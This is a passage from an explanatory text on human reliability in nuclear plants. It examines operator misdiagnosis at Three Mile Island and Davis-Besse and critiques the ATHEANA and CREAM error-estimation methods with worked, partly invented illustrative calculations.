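Distrust of an instrument is harder to judge, because instruments do fail. A pulse oximeter, which measures the oxygen in a patient's blood, can be unreliable when blood flow is poor, so a reading of 80% may be a false reading or an emergency. Doubt becomes a problem when people apply it only to readings they don't like. Trusting an instrument too much is no better. At Crystal River 3, a nuclear plant in Florida, a spray valve stuck open and slowly lowered the reactor's pressure while the panel showed it closed. The operators, who could not understand the drop, raised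 the power to bring the pressure back up. After the reactor shut down automatically, they temporarily bypassed some of its safety systems. A senior shift superintendent thought through what could make the pressure fall and ended the leak by closing another valve on the spray line.

A backup instrument helps only if someone checks it. Youmans and Ohlsson trained people to operate a simulated machine and then made an instrument fail. In both experiments, the operators adapted by switching to a worse decision rule instead of turning to another source of information.

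Finally, a correct explanation can stop being sufficient. One crew at the second plant attributed the falling pressurizer level to cooling, and they were partly right. They started another pump to restore the level, and then had to allow for its effect when judging whether the level was behaving normally. When the drain tank's high-level alarm sounded, an operator suspected that the relief valve was leaking and closed the block valve. The level recovered, and the supervisor realized that the leak had caused part of the fall. An additional cause like this is easy to miss, because checking the first explanation confirms that it is still true.

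### What the procedures left to the crews

In the first version of the leak into the low-pressure system, the crews eventually reached a step that required them to identify and isolate the leak but did not say how. They studied system diagrams and alarm printouts, and some sent people to search. Eight of the 11 crews ended with a single explanation for all the symptoms, while two concluded that there were two unrelated leaks. In the second version, a suitable procedure existed, but the crews could not always reach it by following the steps. One crew realized it was looping between two procedures and found another route to the one it needed.

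In the first version of the leak, five crews began with poor explanations, and three later corrected themselves. Each time, the better explanation came from someone other than the person who proposed the first. *Behind Human Error* reports the same pattern in earlier research by Woods and colleagues, where it usually took someone with a fresh point of view to break a crew's fixation. Three cases are not many, but they fit what happened at Three Mile Island if the supervisor arriving for the next shift did suggest closing the block valve.

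Following the procedures literally could also do harm. Crews at the second plant who had restored the feedwater returned to a procedure with a step that would have cut it off again. All eight crews that reached the step skipped it. A later step required them to start emergency injection if the pressure was low. All seven crews that got that far skipped it too, because they attributed the low pressure to the cooling. Five crews were right, but in the other two cases the relief valve was still leaking.

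### Davis-Besse, 1977

Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a crew at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had the same make of reactor, faced the same problem and solved it. On September 24, 1977, the plant lost feedwater. The relief valve stuck open, the pressurizer level rose, and the operators turned off high-pressure injection. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor, later described the event for Atomic Insights. Five licensed operators took part in the decision to stop injection or went along with it. For about twenty minutes, the plant and crew behaved almost exactly as those at Three Mile Island later would. Then Derivan realized what was happening, and the crew stopped the leak.

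Training cannot explain why one crew revised its diagnosis and the other did not, because both had been taught the same rule and had followed it. The Davis-Besse crew had more time because their reactor was running at only 9% power, as the Kemeny Commission noted, so its fuel gave off much less heat after shutdown. But the core at Three Mile Island also stayed covered for about two hours, so finding the valve after twenty minutes would probably have saved it too, provided the crew had replaced the lost water. How soon someone reconsidered the diagnosis mattered most, and with only two crews to compare, chance may explain much of the difference in timing.

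The Davis-Besse crew did not immediately change their actions even after they reached the right diagnosis. Derivan recalls that the level gauge and their training still made them reluctant to restart injection once they understood why the gauge had gone off scale. The Three Mile Island crew were likewise slow to restore full injection after closing the block valve.

Derivan blames the reactor's supplier, Babcock & Wilcox. He says the company taught a rule that was correct for leaks from the water-filled parts of the circuit, but did not understand that a leak from the top of the pressurizer makes its water level rise. Operators who broke the rule could fail the company's certification exam. Derivan has an interest in blaming the company, since his own crew turned off the pumps, but the company's internal correspondence supports him.

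On November 1, 1977, a Babcock & Wilcox employee named Kelly wrote a memo pointing out that the Davis-Besse operators had stopped injection when the pressurizer level began to recover, without regard to the pressure. Kelly asked colleagues for their "thoughts" and suggested new guidelines, but did not mention that the level had risen because water in the circuit was boiling. A colleague named Walters replied nine days later that the operators had acted correctly, given their training. Walters and the training department both assumed that pressure and pressurizer level would move in the same direction during a loss-of-coolant accident, although the Davis-Besse event had shown otherwise. The engineers interpreted the evidence to fit the old explanation, as the crew had, even though they had no time pressure or alarms to deal with.

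The plant's own report was no more help. The NRC's regional office complained that the report did not list stopping injection as an operator error. The person mainly responsible for writing it had been in the control room, had the same training as the operators and did not think stopping injection was an error. The later warning from another Babcock & Wilcox engineer did not reach the Three Mile Island operators either. When Derivan saw the television reports in March 1979, he could not believe that those operators had not been told.

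### Judging a commitment without the outcome

A serious objection to the whole idea of fixation is that it may depend on hindsight. Investigators know that the valve was open, so they can pick out the cues in the record that pointed to it and ask how anyone could have missed them. The crew had to interpret those cues without knowing that. Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, describe research in which anesthesiologists judged the same care substandard when they believed the patient had come to harm and acceptable when they did not. In other experiments, people who knew how an event had turned out overestimated how predictable it had been, even when the researchers warned them about this. Woods and Cook argue that people's decisions usually make sense given what they know, what they are attending to and the goals they are trying to balance.

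Holding on to a diagnosis is also often right. At the second plant in the simulator study, seven crews considered starting emergency injection by hand because they were worried about the falling level or pressure. All seven decided that cooling explained the readings and left injection off at that point. Six of them had no leak, but the seventh did, although according to Roth and colleagues the readings with a small leak were not very different from those without one. Someone who knew only the outcomes might praise the six crews for their steady judgment and call the seventh fixated. Changing course too readily is also risky. One of the six crews without a leak later started injection because the level was below a written limit, and so risked losing the feedwater it had just restored.

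Comparisons like this one are the best evidence of whether a crew's commitment to a diagnosis is reasonable. If crews without the fault see much the same readings, the readings have a likelihood ratio near 1 and a crew can reasonably keep its diagnosis. The seventh crew's decision was defensible based on the level and pressure alone. It would have been much less defensible if the crew had also known that the drain tank was filling, because cooling does not fill the tank.

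The crew's expectations about what would happen next also matter. Cooling should make the pressurizer level fall, so a crew that blames cooling should be troubled when the level rises. If they accept the rise as easily as they accepted the fall, no reading is likely to change their minds. Recordings made at the time can show what the crew expected better than interviews can, because people who know the outcome misremember what they knew before it. Whoever assesses the recordings should not know the outcome either, since warning people about hindsight bias does not remove it.

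It also matters whether the crew could easily test their diagnosis. Closing the block valve could show whether the relief valve was leaking, and the crew could usually reopen it easily, though one supervisor in the simulator study decided against closing it because he feared it might not open again. During the Apollo 13 mission in 1970, the flight director Glynn Lunney faced a test that he could not undo. After an explosion, his controllers wanted to shut a valve in one of the spacecraft's fuel cells, which would have ended any hope of getting power from that cell. Lunney asked repeatedly whether the falling oxygen pressure might be levelling off. He agreed to shut the valve only after a controller had consulted his staff one last time and still could not report that it was. Lunney later called this "stalling", but he was asking for the one reading that could have changed the decision.

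By these standards, the Three Mile Island crew's belief that the relief valve had shut was reasonable in the first minute but hard to defend by five o'clock, when they still had not tried the block valve.

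## ATHEANA: finding the situations that make an error likely

An investigator can go through a past misdiagnosis cue by cue, but a risk analyst has to estimate the probability of one before it happens. For many years, analysts based this estimate largely on how much time the crew would have.

### Reading the probability off a clock

A time-reliability curve gives the probability that a crew has still not responded correctly a given number of minutes into an event. Dougherty (1993), in *Context and human reliability analysis*, names it as one of two approaches that nuclear risk assessments had used extensively. In the other, analysts break a task into small steps and assign an error probability to each. The standard example is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, from a handbook by Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann. Swain's time curve had a median of about four minutes, so half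 of crews would have responded correctly by then.

Curves of this kind fall steeply. For illustration, take Swain's median and invent the spread by supposing that one crew in ten needs more than 12 minutes. If the logarithm of the response time follows a normal distribution, then

P(no correct response by t minutes) = 1 − Φ(ln(t/4) / 0.857)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 3% at 20 minutes, 0.08% at one hour and 0.004%, or about one in 27,000, at two hours. The core at Three Mile Island stayed covered for about two hours, so on a curve like this the crew's failure looks almost impossible. At long times the values become so small that some analysts refused to use them. John Wreathall, who later helped to develop ATHEANA, went no lower than about one in 100,000.

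Such a curve treats diagnosis as a search that eventually succeeds, which does not describe what happened at Three Mile Island. The crew had an explanation within five minutes and spent the rest of the two hours interpreting new evidence to fit it, rather than searching for another. Extra time helps a crew with no explanation much more than a crew with the wrong one.

The curve also doesn't account for harmful actions. A crew that "fails to respond" leaves the automatic systems alone, and at Three Mile Island, leaving the injection pumps alone would have saved the core. Dougherty calls the approach simple but "virtually impervious to context". Analysts could adjust the result for poor training or displays, but they had to decide for themselves when and by how much.

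### Contexts in place of random errors

ATHEANA came out of an NRC project to deal with errors of commission. In *A Technique for Human Error Analysis (ATHEANA)* (1996), Cooper, Ramey-Smith and colleagues began with what crews had done in accidents and near misses. Six months before Three Mile Island, reviewers of the Reactor Safety Study had already complained that it ignored the possibility that operators might make an accident worse. After Three Mile Island, the industry rewrote its procedures and retrained its operators, but in 1995 an NRC office still counted 14 events in 41 months in which crews had wrongly bypassed or defeated automatic safety systems.

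One case that Cooper and colleagues analyzed took place at the Oconee 3 reactor in South Carolina in March 1991. While the reactor was shut down, workers tested a valve on a line to the emergency sump. The plate that should have blocked this line had been fitted to another, and several independent checks had missed the mistake, so the test let water drain out of the reactor. When the operators saw the water level fall, they suspected the gauge, and they thought washing work might have set off two sump alarms. To restore the level, they lined up the pumps to a storage tank, but water from the tank drained through the same line. About 14,000 gallons escaped in total. The operators believed their instruments only after technicians in the containment building reported that the level was falling and radiation was rising.

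Each of these explanations would have been reasonable on most days. Cooper and colleagues found the same pattern in other serious events. The plant behaved outside the expected range, the crew did not understand why, they missed or discounted evidence of its real state, and the prepared plans did not fit the situation. Crews rarely failed this way because of a random lapse in an otherwise ordinary accident.

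Cooper and colleagues therefore proposed looking for the combinations of plant conditions and performance-shaping factors that make crews likely to err, which they named error-forcing contexts. In these contexts, the mental shortcuts that normally let operators act in time lead them to the wrong answer. At their strongest, Cooper and colleagues say that such a context practically guarantees an error. If so, the probability of the error is close to the probability that the context arises, and the analyst can estimate much of that from ordinary engineering data, such as how often a gauge fails or a valve sticks.

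### From the base case to a misleading one

The NRC issued a heavily revised version of the method in 2000, in *Technical Basis and Implementation Guidelines for A Technique for Human Event Analysis*. In 2007 it issued a simpler manual, the *ATHEANA User's Guide*, which sets out nine steps. In the first two, analysts decide what question they want to answer and how much of the plant's operation to cover.

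In the third step, analysts describe the base case, which is how the accident would ordinarily unfold, including what each important gauge would show and when. The 2007 manual calls this the nominal context. Like most risk models, it assumes for convenience that equipment fails completely and all at once, that instruments work unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise, and that every crew performs alike.

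The fourth step defines the human failure event and divides it into unsafe acts where that is useful. In the NRC's example, a plant has lost both its main and its auxiliary feedwater, and the operators must cool the core by "feed and bleed", which means pumping cold water into the primary circuit and letting hot water out. The human failure event is that they fail to do this. They may never start, or they may start and then stop too soon, which is an error of commission. The way an operator stops a pump can also matter, because a pump switched to "off" may restart on a new automatic signal, while one whose switch is pulled into the locked position stays off until somebody releases it.

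Next, the analysts look for weak points in the procedures, training, displays and informal rules that the crew relies on. A rule like "never let the pressurizer fill up" would count as a weak point.

The sixth step, the search for deviations, is the core of the method. The analysts keep to the same accident in the risk model but vary the details to find versions that would mislead a trained crew. Forester, Bley and colleagues, in *A Description of the Revised ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis)*, explain that they organized this search around the idea of a mismatch, for instance between how the plant behaves and how training has led the crew to expect it to behave. They recommend four searches:

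- Vary the physical course of the accident with prompts such as "larger", "smaller", "faster" and "slower", a technique borrowed from chemical-plant safety studies.
- Go to each important decision point in the procedures and work out what version of the accident would send the crew the wrong way.
- Look for faults in supporting systems that would disable or confuse several pieces of equipment together.
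- Use tables of known difficulties to find anything that the other searches missed.

For the feed-and-bleed example, the NRC suggests several deviations. The auxiliary feedwater might run weakly for a while before it fails, so that the crew have already passed the step for starting feed and bleed when they need it. The fault might look so easy to repair that they wait for the repair. A key gauge might be out of service for calibration. Unrelated alarms might distract the crew, or a crew that works slowly and methodically might be on shift when time is short. The analysts discard deviations that are too improbable or would make no difference.

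The same search might have uncovered the danger at Three Mile Island. An analyst in 1978 could have taken a leak low in the circuit as the base case, in which level and pressure both fall, and then moved the leak to the top of the pressurizer, which would have made the level rise. By checking which instructions apply to a rising level, the analyst would have found the rule about cutting back injection. But this is easy to see only with hindsight. Engineers at the reactor's supplier knew of a real example from Davis-Besse and still assumed that level and pressure would move together. The search works only if somebody on the team understands the plant better than the crew whose error they are trying to predict.

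In the seventh step, the analysts consider whether new alarms, later procedure steps or newly arrived staff would lead the crew to correct the unsafe act in time. In the eighth, they estimate the probabilities, and in the ninth, they put the results into the risk model.

### The formula

The probability of a human failure event is a weighted average over contexts. With the chance of recovery written as a separate factor, the formula is

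P(event) = Σ P(context) × P(unsafe act | context) × P(no recovery | unsafe act, context)

where the sum runs over all the contexts, including the base case, and over all the unsafe acts that could cause the event. The NRC's 2007 manual uses only two factors, because its probability for the unsafe act already allows for recovery.

The manual works through an invented case with two contexts and two unsafe acts. The accident follows the base case 90% of the time and a more difficult version 10% of the time. The probability that the crew never start feed and bleed is 0.01 in the base case and 0.1 in the difficult one. The probability that they stop it too soon is 0.0001 and 0.01. The total is

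0.9 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.02

The difficult version occurs a tenth of the time but contributes more than half of the total. An analyst who considered only the base case would have estimated about 0.01.

The difference can be much larger when the context is as misleading as it was in 1979. The following table applies the three-factor formula to a small leak at a plant like Three Mile Island. In the event analyzed, the crew cut back injection and do not restore it before the core is uncovered. All the numbers are invented.

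| Context | P(context) | P(crew cut injection) | P(no recovery) | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leak low in the circuit, so level and pressure both fall | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.0007 |
| Relief valve stuck open, no other faults | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.018 |
| Relief valve stuck open, discharge pipe hot for weeks, emergency feedwater blocked | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.045 |

The total is about 0.064, or one leak in 16. Someone who considered only the first context would get 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001, about 64 times lower. The 0.9 is based on the crews at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island, who both cut injection when the level rose. The 0.5 is based on one of them finding the leak in time. Two crews are far too few to establish either value.

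Keeping the second and third factors separate helps show what each condition does. The rising level and the training led the crew to cut injection, and they would probably have done so even if the discharge pipe had been cool. The hot pipe and the feedwater problem made it harder to discover the mistake. If better training about leaks from the top of the pressurizer reduced 0.9 to 0.1 in both rows, the total would fall to about 0.008.

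The result also depends on whether the analysts think of the right contexts. If they had not thought of the hot pipe and the blocked feedwater, that tenth of all leaks would have gone into the second row, and the total would have been 0.028, less than half as large. They cannot tell from the arithmetic that a context is missing.

### A trial run and a 600-fold disagreement

Cooper and colleagues tried the method on a small leak at the Surry plant in Virginia. The unsafe act they chose was operators turning off the injection pumps in the mistaken belief that the conditions for doing so were met. The written procedure allowed them to turn off the pumps only if the water was well below its boiling point, the steam generators were removing heat, the pressure was holding up, and the pressurizer level was above 11%.

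The team then looked for faults that would make these conditions appear to be met. Pressure gauges stuck at a high reading would take care of two of them, because the crew work out the margin to boiling from the pressure. A stuck-open relief valve would take care of the level. The team assumed that half of small leaks come from relief valves, that two of the four pressure gauges would be stuck high one time in a hundred, and that the crew would be too tired to notice their mistake 15% of the time:

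0.5 × 0.01 × 0.15 = 0.00075

If a small leak occurred every 50 years, this sequence would damage the core about once in 67,000 years. The team concluded that an error which risk models had left out could add noticeably to the risk of an accident. They described their estimates as rough, and the last one, 15%, was very rough. It is approximately the share of the day between 2 and 6 a.m., so using it means assuming that every crew on duty in those hours would persist in the error until the core was damaged, and that no crew would at any other time.

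Dougherty, in *Human errors of commission revisited* (1997), criticized this calculation. He welcomed the attempt to describe how such errors arise, but argued that the team had considered only the parts of the context that make errors likely. After 1979, American plants adopted procedures that direct crews to keep checking whether the core is being cooled, whatever they think has happened. A crew that turned off injection would repeatedly come to instructions to turn it back on. Within minutes, leaking water would raise the pressure and radiation in the containment building. Specialists would arrive at a technical support centre within 30 to 60 minutes, and the core would take hours to melt.

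Dougherty replaced the 15% with a chain of estimates. He started with a 3.2% chance that operators notice symptoms but misinterpret them, and multiplied it by six for the early morning. He then multiplied by 0.5 for the chance that the shift's technical adviser does not correct them, by 0.14 for the chance that the support centre does not, and by 0.14 twice more for the later warnings. The result was about 0.00025, 600 times lower than 15%, which reduced the estimated frequency of core damage to once in 40 million years.

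He drew partly on an event at the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska on July 3, 1992. An electrical fault shut down the reactor, and a safety valve on the pressurizer stuck partly open. The pressure gauge on the front panel read too high, while two correct gauges were out of sight on a back panel. Relying on the front gauge, the crew followed the procedure for stopping injection and shut off two of the three pumps. A technical adviser who did not normally work with the crew found that the gauges disagreed, but the senior operator believed the man at the panel, whom he knew. The plant came to no harm, and reviewers praised the crew's overall handling of the event.

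The Fort Calhoun event gives each side some support. A real crew did reduce injection during a leak because of a false pressure reading, much like the hypothetical scenario in the Surry trial. The event even happened at night, on a holiday weekend, at the start of a shift. But the error had negligible consequences, and Dougherty thinks it could not have persisted for hours.

Dougherty's assumptions about the procedures are better supported than his assumptions about the people. In the simulator study by Roth and colleagues, the procedures would eventually have led even the crews that never found the leak to prevent severe core damage. In using factors of 0.14, Dougherty also assumes that the support centre usually corrects the crew's mistakes, and usually does so again when new warnings arrive. But at Three Mile Island, engineers and managers who came in later struggled with the same readings.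 The true probability may well be between the two estimates, but neither calculation gives much idea where.

### The word "forcing"

Dougherty also objected to the name of ATHEANA's central concept, the "error-forcing context". He credited the argument to his fellow analyst Martin Stutzke. If a situation forces an action, the crew had no chance of success, and it makes little sense to call the action an error. If the crew did have a chance, the situation did not force the action.

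The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel that advises the NRC, made a related complaint in its letter of December 1999, *NUREG-1624, Revision 1, "Technical Basis and Implementation Guidelines"*. The revised method defined an error-forcing context as one in which human error is likely, but a later chapter allowed for one so weak that it made an unsafe act no more likely than usual. The committee called for a different term.

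The NRC kept the term but weakened the definition. The 2007 manual defines an error-forcing context as a situation in which unsafe acts are "more likely to occur", and does not suggest that they are almost certain. This fits the evidence better, since crews have recovered from very misleading situations. But the manual still uses the term somewhat loosely. Its formula applies the abbreviation for "error-forcing context" to every context in the sum, including the nominal one, which need not force any error.

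When the definition required a context to practically guarantee the error, analysts only had to estimate how often the context occurs. Now that the context need only make the error more likely, they also need the probability of the error within that context, which engineering data will not supply.

### Cost and dependence on the analyst

The developers had already heard many of these concerns at a peer review in Seattle in June 1998. Forester, Ramey-Smith and colleagues published the criticisms with their replies in *Discussion of Comments from a Peer Review*. One of the four reviewers was Erik Hollnagel, whose book on his own method, CREAM, had come out that January. The reviewers thought ATHEANA was a real advance, mainly because it could explain how an error might happen and so suggest what to change. They were much less impressed by its numbers, which they found weakly supported and too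 dependent on expert judgment.

The reviewers also found ATHEANA cumbersome and presumably very expensive. A good analysis needs plant operators, risk analysts and specialists in human behaviour to work together for a long time, and one reviewer pointed out that few organizations would pay for this without a clear benefit. The Advisory Committee feared that the effort would discourage analysts from trying the method. It had seen ATHEANA applied to a fire and was not convinced that the results were better than those of cheaper methods. The analysts in that example had not even identified their error-forcing contexts explicitly.

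Forester and colleagues conceded that applying ATHEANA carefully takes significant resources. They said it "remains to be seen" whether the method would uncover many errors that raise the calculated risk. Their main defence was that understanding why operators might fail is useful even if the calculated risk hardly changes. For the 2000 revision they concentrated on the search for deviations. They said the earlier instructions for this search had too many places where "and then a miracle has to occur". The 2007 manual adds advice on when ATHEANA is worth using, in line with the committee's request for a way to screen out actions that do not need it.

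The NRC has used ATHEANA for at least one important decision. It studied whether cold water could crack an ageing reactor vessel that was hot and under pressure, and the results helped show that the agency could relax its rule on this danger. But the analysts used a somewhat abbreviated form of the method, which suggests that even the NRC did not want to pay for the full version.

The reviewers also worried that two teams would get different answers, because much of the search is brainstorming and the result depends on who is in the room. One reviewer proposed tables giving the effect of each performance-shaping factor on the probability of error. The developers agreed that analysts needed more guidance but rejected the tables because they thought the factors work in combination. A misleading light may do little damage by itself but a great deal when the operators' training leads them to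 the same wrong conclusion. This is a good reason to avoid separate multipliers, but analysts using the same table would tend to agree. The dispute over the Surry trial had already shown that they may not when they judge a situation as a whole.

Other requests went largely unmet. Both the reviewers and the committee wanted the method to account for management and safety culture, which affect how operators balance safety against the cost of a shutdown. The developers answered that there was no accepted way to model these influences. They also admitted that they handled recovery case by case and had no formal treatment of how one error makes another more likely. In 2007 the NRC still left this dependence between errors to the experts' judgment.

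### Getting numbers from experts

For the early trials at a working plant, the developers took error probabilities from HEART, an older method. The Advisory Committee objected that nobody had adapted HEART to ATHEANA, and that the developers had ignored a large body of research on how to obtain probabilities from experts. By 2004 the developers had written a paper on obtaining probabilities from experts, which the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2004) circulated to its members before a meeting. The new approach became the main addition in the 2007 manual.

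The NRC recommends a panel of three to six people who meet in one room. The panel should include operators if possible, and the plant's trainers are especially valuable because they have watched many crews in many situations. A facilitator who understands probability and how people misjudge it explains the context and the unsafe act, then asks the members what evidence they have about how a crew would behave, before anyone mentions a number. Each member gives an estimate and a range, and the group works towards a shared estimate.

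The facilitator's wording can change how operators answer. Operators who hear "What is the chance that you might fail to start a needed pump?" will explain why they could not possibly fail. If the facilitator instead describes the situation and the readings and asks what they would do next, they may answer quite differently because, as in the control room, they do not know that the pump is the concern.

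The manual also contains a scale that links verbal judgments of likelihood to suggested probabilities. People use words like "unlikely" for very different numbers, so a common scale at least lets two experts see whether they really disagree. It doesn't make either of them right, because the probabilities are starting points for discussion, not measured error rates.

Experts are also prone to more systematic mistakes. They often rely too much on their own experience, and may treat something they have not seen in 20 years as impossible. Yet an event that happens once in 20 years on average has about a 37% chance of not happening in any given 20-year period. Experts also give ranges that are too narrow. In research cited by the NRC, people gave ranges that they were supposed to be 98% sure contained the true value, but about half the ranges missed it. To counter this, the facilitator asks for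 the highest and lowest plausible values first, because people who begin with a best guess tend to stay too close to it, even when the starting number was arbitrary.

These precautions deal with errors of judgment better than with errors of knowledge. In 1978, a panel of operators and trainers from plants like Three Mile Island would probably have agreed that level and pressure fall together in a leak, but only because they had all learned it from the same supplier, so their agreement would have been little stronger evidence than one person's opinion.

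## CREAM: estimating error from working conditions and degree of control

Analysts using Erik Hollnagel's Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM) look up error probabilities in printed tables, whereas ATHEANA analysts get theirs from a panel of experts who discuss one situation at length. Adhikari, Bayley and colleagues (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis*, describe CREAM as the most widely used of the newer methods that emphasize context, but find it slow to apply and difficult without training in human factors.

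In *CREAM*, an introduction from about 2002, Hollnagel argues that technology has moved industrial work from "doing" towards "thinking", so an analyst needs to know when thinking becomes unreliable. He says this depends on how much control people have over their situation. A crew in good control looks ahead and weighs its options, but as it loses control it starts reacting to whatever happened last. The degree of control depends on working conditions, which an analyst can rate without first imagining any particular error.

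### The four control modes

Hollnagel divided control into four modes and gave each an interval for the probability that an action fails.

| Control mode | How people choose the next action | Probability of failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scrambled | Haphazardly, because events leave no chance to think | 0.1 to 1 |
| Opportunistic | From the most obvious features of the situation, by habit or resemblance | 0.01 to 0.5 |
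| Tactical | By following known procedures, with some improvisation | 0.001 to 0.1 |
| Strategic | By considering wider goals, with enough time to do so | 0.000005 to 0.01 |

The intervals are wide and overlap. The strategic interval spans a factor of 2,000, and a failure probability of 0.05 could belong to a tactical or an opportunistic crew.

### Counting good and bad conditions

The basic version of CREAM is a quick screen for tasks that deserve closer study. The analyst rates nine "common performance conditions": adequacy of the organization; working conditions such as lighting, noise and interruptions; adequacy of the control panel and other operational support; availability of procedures and plans; number of goals people must pursue at once; available time; time of day; adequacy of training and experience; and quality of crew collaboration.

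Each condition has a few fixed levels, and each level improves reliability, reduces it or makes no significant difference. Training, for instance, can be "adequate, high experience" (improves), "adequate, limited experience" (no difference) or "inadequate" (reduces). The number of goals and the time of day can only reduce reliability or leave it unchanged.

Some conditions depend on others, so the analyst then corrects for this. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2021) set out the four rules for doing so in *Human reliability analysis of high-temperature molten metal operation*. Collaboration, for example, counts as reducing reliability if both the organization and the training do. Available time counts as reducing it if at least four of these five do: working conditions, the panel, procedures, the number of goals and the time of day. Similar rules cover working conditions and the number of goals, and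 all four rules also apply to conditions that improve reliability.

Finally, the analyst counts the conditions that reduce reliability and those that improve it, and plots the two counts on a diagram divided into the four control modes. Adhikari and colleagues give the example of restarting a furnace after an automatic shutdown, with no written procedure and little training. Three conditions reduce reliability and one improves it, which puts the operator in the opportunistic mode, with a failure probability between 0.01 and 0.5. The operator would probably proceed by trial and error.

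### Scoring the 1979 crew

The same method can be applied to the Three Mile Island crew's failure to recognize, before the core was uncovered, that the primary circuit was losing water. The scores below are judgments based on the record of the accident.

| Condition | Level | Reason | Effect on reliability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Organization | Deficient | Warnings from earlier events never reached the crew | Reduced |
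| Working conditions | Incompatible | More than 100 alarms, which they could not silence selectively | Reduced |
| Panel and support | Inappropriate | The valve light followed the control signal; the drain tank gauges were behind the panel | Reduced |
| Procedures | Inappropriate | They did not identify a stuck-open relief valve as a continuing loss of coolant | Reduced |
| Number of goals | More than capacity | Feedwater, pressurizer level, sump and shaking pumps all needed attention | Reduced |
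| Available time | Temporarily inadequate | The first minutes were hectic, but the core stayed covered for about two hours | Not significant |
| Time of day | Night, unadjusted | The accident began at 4 a.m. | Reduced |
| Training | Inadequate | It did not cover a leak from the top of the pressurizer | Reduced |
| Collaboration | Efficient | There is no sign that the crew worked badly together | Not significant |

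Seven of the nine conditions reduce reliability and none improves it. After the corrections, the other two also reduce it: time because all five conditions it depends on are bad, and collaboration because the organization and the training are both bad. With all nine reducing reliability, the worst possible result, the crew were in the scrambled mode, with a failure probability between 0.1 and 1.

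That interval is believable, but the description of the crew is unconvincing. Edward Frederick was applying a rule from training when he cut back injection, which is tactical control, or opportunistic control at worst, rather than haphazard action. He was in control of his actions but misunderstood the state of the plant, and a scale of control does not represent that combination well.

The scores also reflect hindsight. An analyst in 1978 might reasonably have rated the organization, panel, procedures, training and collaboration as ordinary, with no effect on reliability. The alarms, the competing goals and the time of day would still have reduced reliability, while two hours would have counted as adequate time, which improves it. Three conditions then reduce reliability and one improves it, the same as for the furnace operator, and none of the corrections applies. The mode becomes opportunistic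 and the lower limit drops from 0.1 to 0.01.

### From conditions to a particular failure

The basic version takes no direct account of the task. Reading a gauge and diagnosing an accident get the same interval if the conditions are the same. In the extended version, the analyst splits the task into activities such as monitoring, comparing or diagnosing, and links each to one of four mental functions: observation, interpretation, planning or execution. The analyst then picks the likeliest failure for each activity from a list of 13. Each failure has a nominal probability, which the analyst multiplies by a weight for each of the nine conditions:

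P(failure) = nominal probability × w₁ × w₂ × … × w₉

If the result is above 1, the analyst sets it to 1. Reer (2008), in *Review of advances in human reliability analysis of errors of commission*, says Hollnagel proposed using the highest failure probability among the steps as the failure probability for the whole task.

At Three Mile Island, the crew had to read the level and pressure (observation), explain them (interpretation), decide what to do about injection (planning) and operate the pumps (execution). They went wrong at interpretation. CREAM lists three interpretation failures: faulty diagnosis, with a nominal probability of 0.2, and decision error and delayed interpretation, each with 0.01. Faulty diagnosis fits best, because the crew quickly settled on a wrong explanation.

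Hollnagel's weights depend on the function as well as the condition. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantitative Study on Human Error in Emergency Activities*, reproduce them in a study of chemical spills. For interpretation, the bad alarms double the probability of failure and the excess of goals doubles it again. Temporarily inadequate time leaves it alone, night work multiplies it by 1.2, inadequate training by 5, and efficient collaboration by 1. The other three conditions also have a weight of 1, so the total is

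2 × 2 × 1 × 1.2 × 5 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 24

The calculated probability of a faulty diagnosis is then 0.2 × 24 = 4.8, which the analyst caps at 1, meaning that the crew was certain to misdiagnose the accident if these scores are right.

The three remaining conditions are the organization, the panel and the procedures. In Hollnagel's table, all three have a weight of 1 for interpretation at every level, from best to worst. The misleading valve light, the hidden gauges and the confusing procedures, which the Kemeny Commission considered central to the crew's confusion, therefore do not change the calculated probability of a faulty diagnosis. The crew saw correctly that the light was dark but misunderstood what that meant. This was an error of interpretation, although a CREAM analyst could argue that the light belongs under observation, where a poor panel multiplies the probability of failure by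 5.

The other steps give odd results too. Both planning failures have a nominal probability of 0.01, and the weights for planning multiply to 300, so by this calculation the crew was also certain to plan badly. For execution, the weights multiply to 192, which raises the probability of performing the wrong type of action from 0.003 to 0.58. It is hard to believe that licensed operators, even tired ones, would mishandle a pump control more than half the time. Multiplying nine weights assumes that each bad condition has its full effect regardless of the others.

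### Changing a debatable score

Two of the scores that matter for interpretation are especially debatable. The crew's training was inadequate for this leak, but the operators were licensed and had passed their exams, so another analyst might choose "adequate, limited experience". Available time could be scored "adequate" because the core stayed covered for two hours, or "continuously inadequate" because one problem followed another.

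| Scores | Total weight | Faulty diagnosis | Decision error or delayed interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As first scored | 24 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Time adequate | 12 | 1 | 0.12 |
| Training adequate, limited experience | 4.8 | 0.96 | 0.048 |
| Both of these changes | 2.4 | 0.48 | 0.024 |
| Time continuously inadequate, training as first scored | 120 | 1 | 1 |

Changing both scores lowers the probability of a decision error tenfold. Choosing a different failure has an even larger effect. One could argue for "delayed interpretation", since someone did eventually close the block valve, and that choice alone reduces the first result from certainty to about one in four. Changing both scores as well reduces it to one in 42.

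The analyst from 1978 would get a total weight of 2.4, the same as the analyst in the fourth row. They disagree completely about the organization, the panel and the procedures, but those disagreements don't affect the calculation.

In the basic version, the same two changes do not change the result. The correction rule, as Wu and colleagues state it, turns adequate time back into a reducing condition because all the conditions that available time depends on are still bad. That leaves seven reducing conditions and no improving ones, so the crew stays in the scrambled mode. The interval for that mode starts at 0.1, well above the extended version's 0.024.

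### The Strathclyde study

In an unpublished working paper, *Sensitivity analysis of the CREAM method for Human Reliability* (2008), Tim Bedford and Clare Bayley of the University of Strathclyde checked how often the two versions disagree. They worked through all 31,104 combinations of levels for the nine conditions. In the basic version, 52% of the combinations led to the tactical mode, 37% to the opportunistic, 7% to the scrambled and 4% to the strategic. These are shares of possible scorings and don't measure how often real workplaces fall into each mode.

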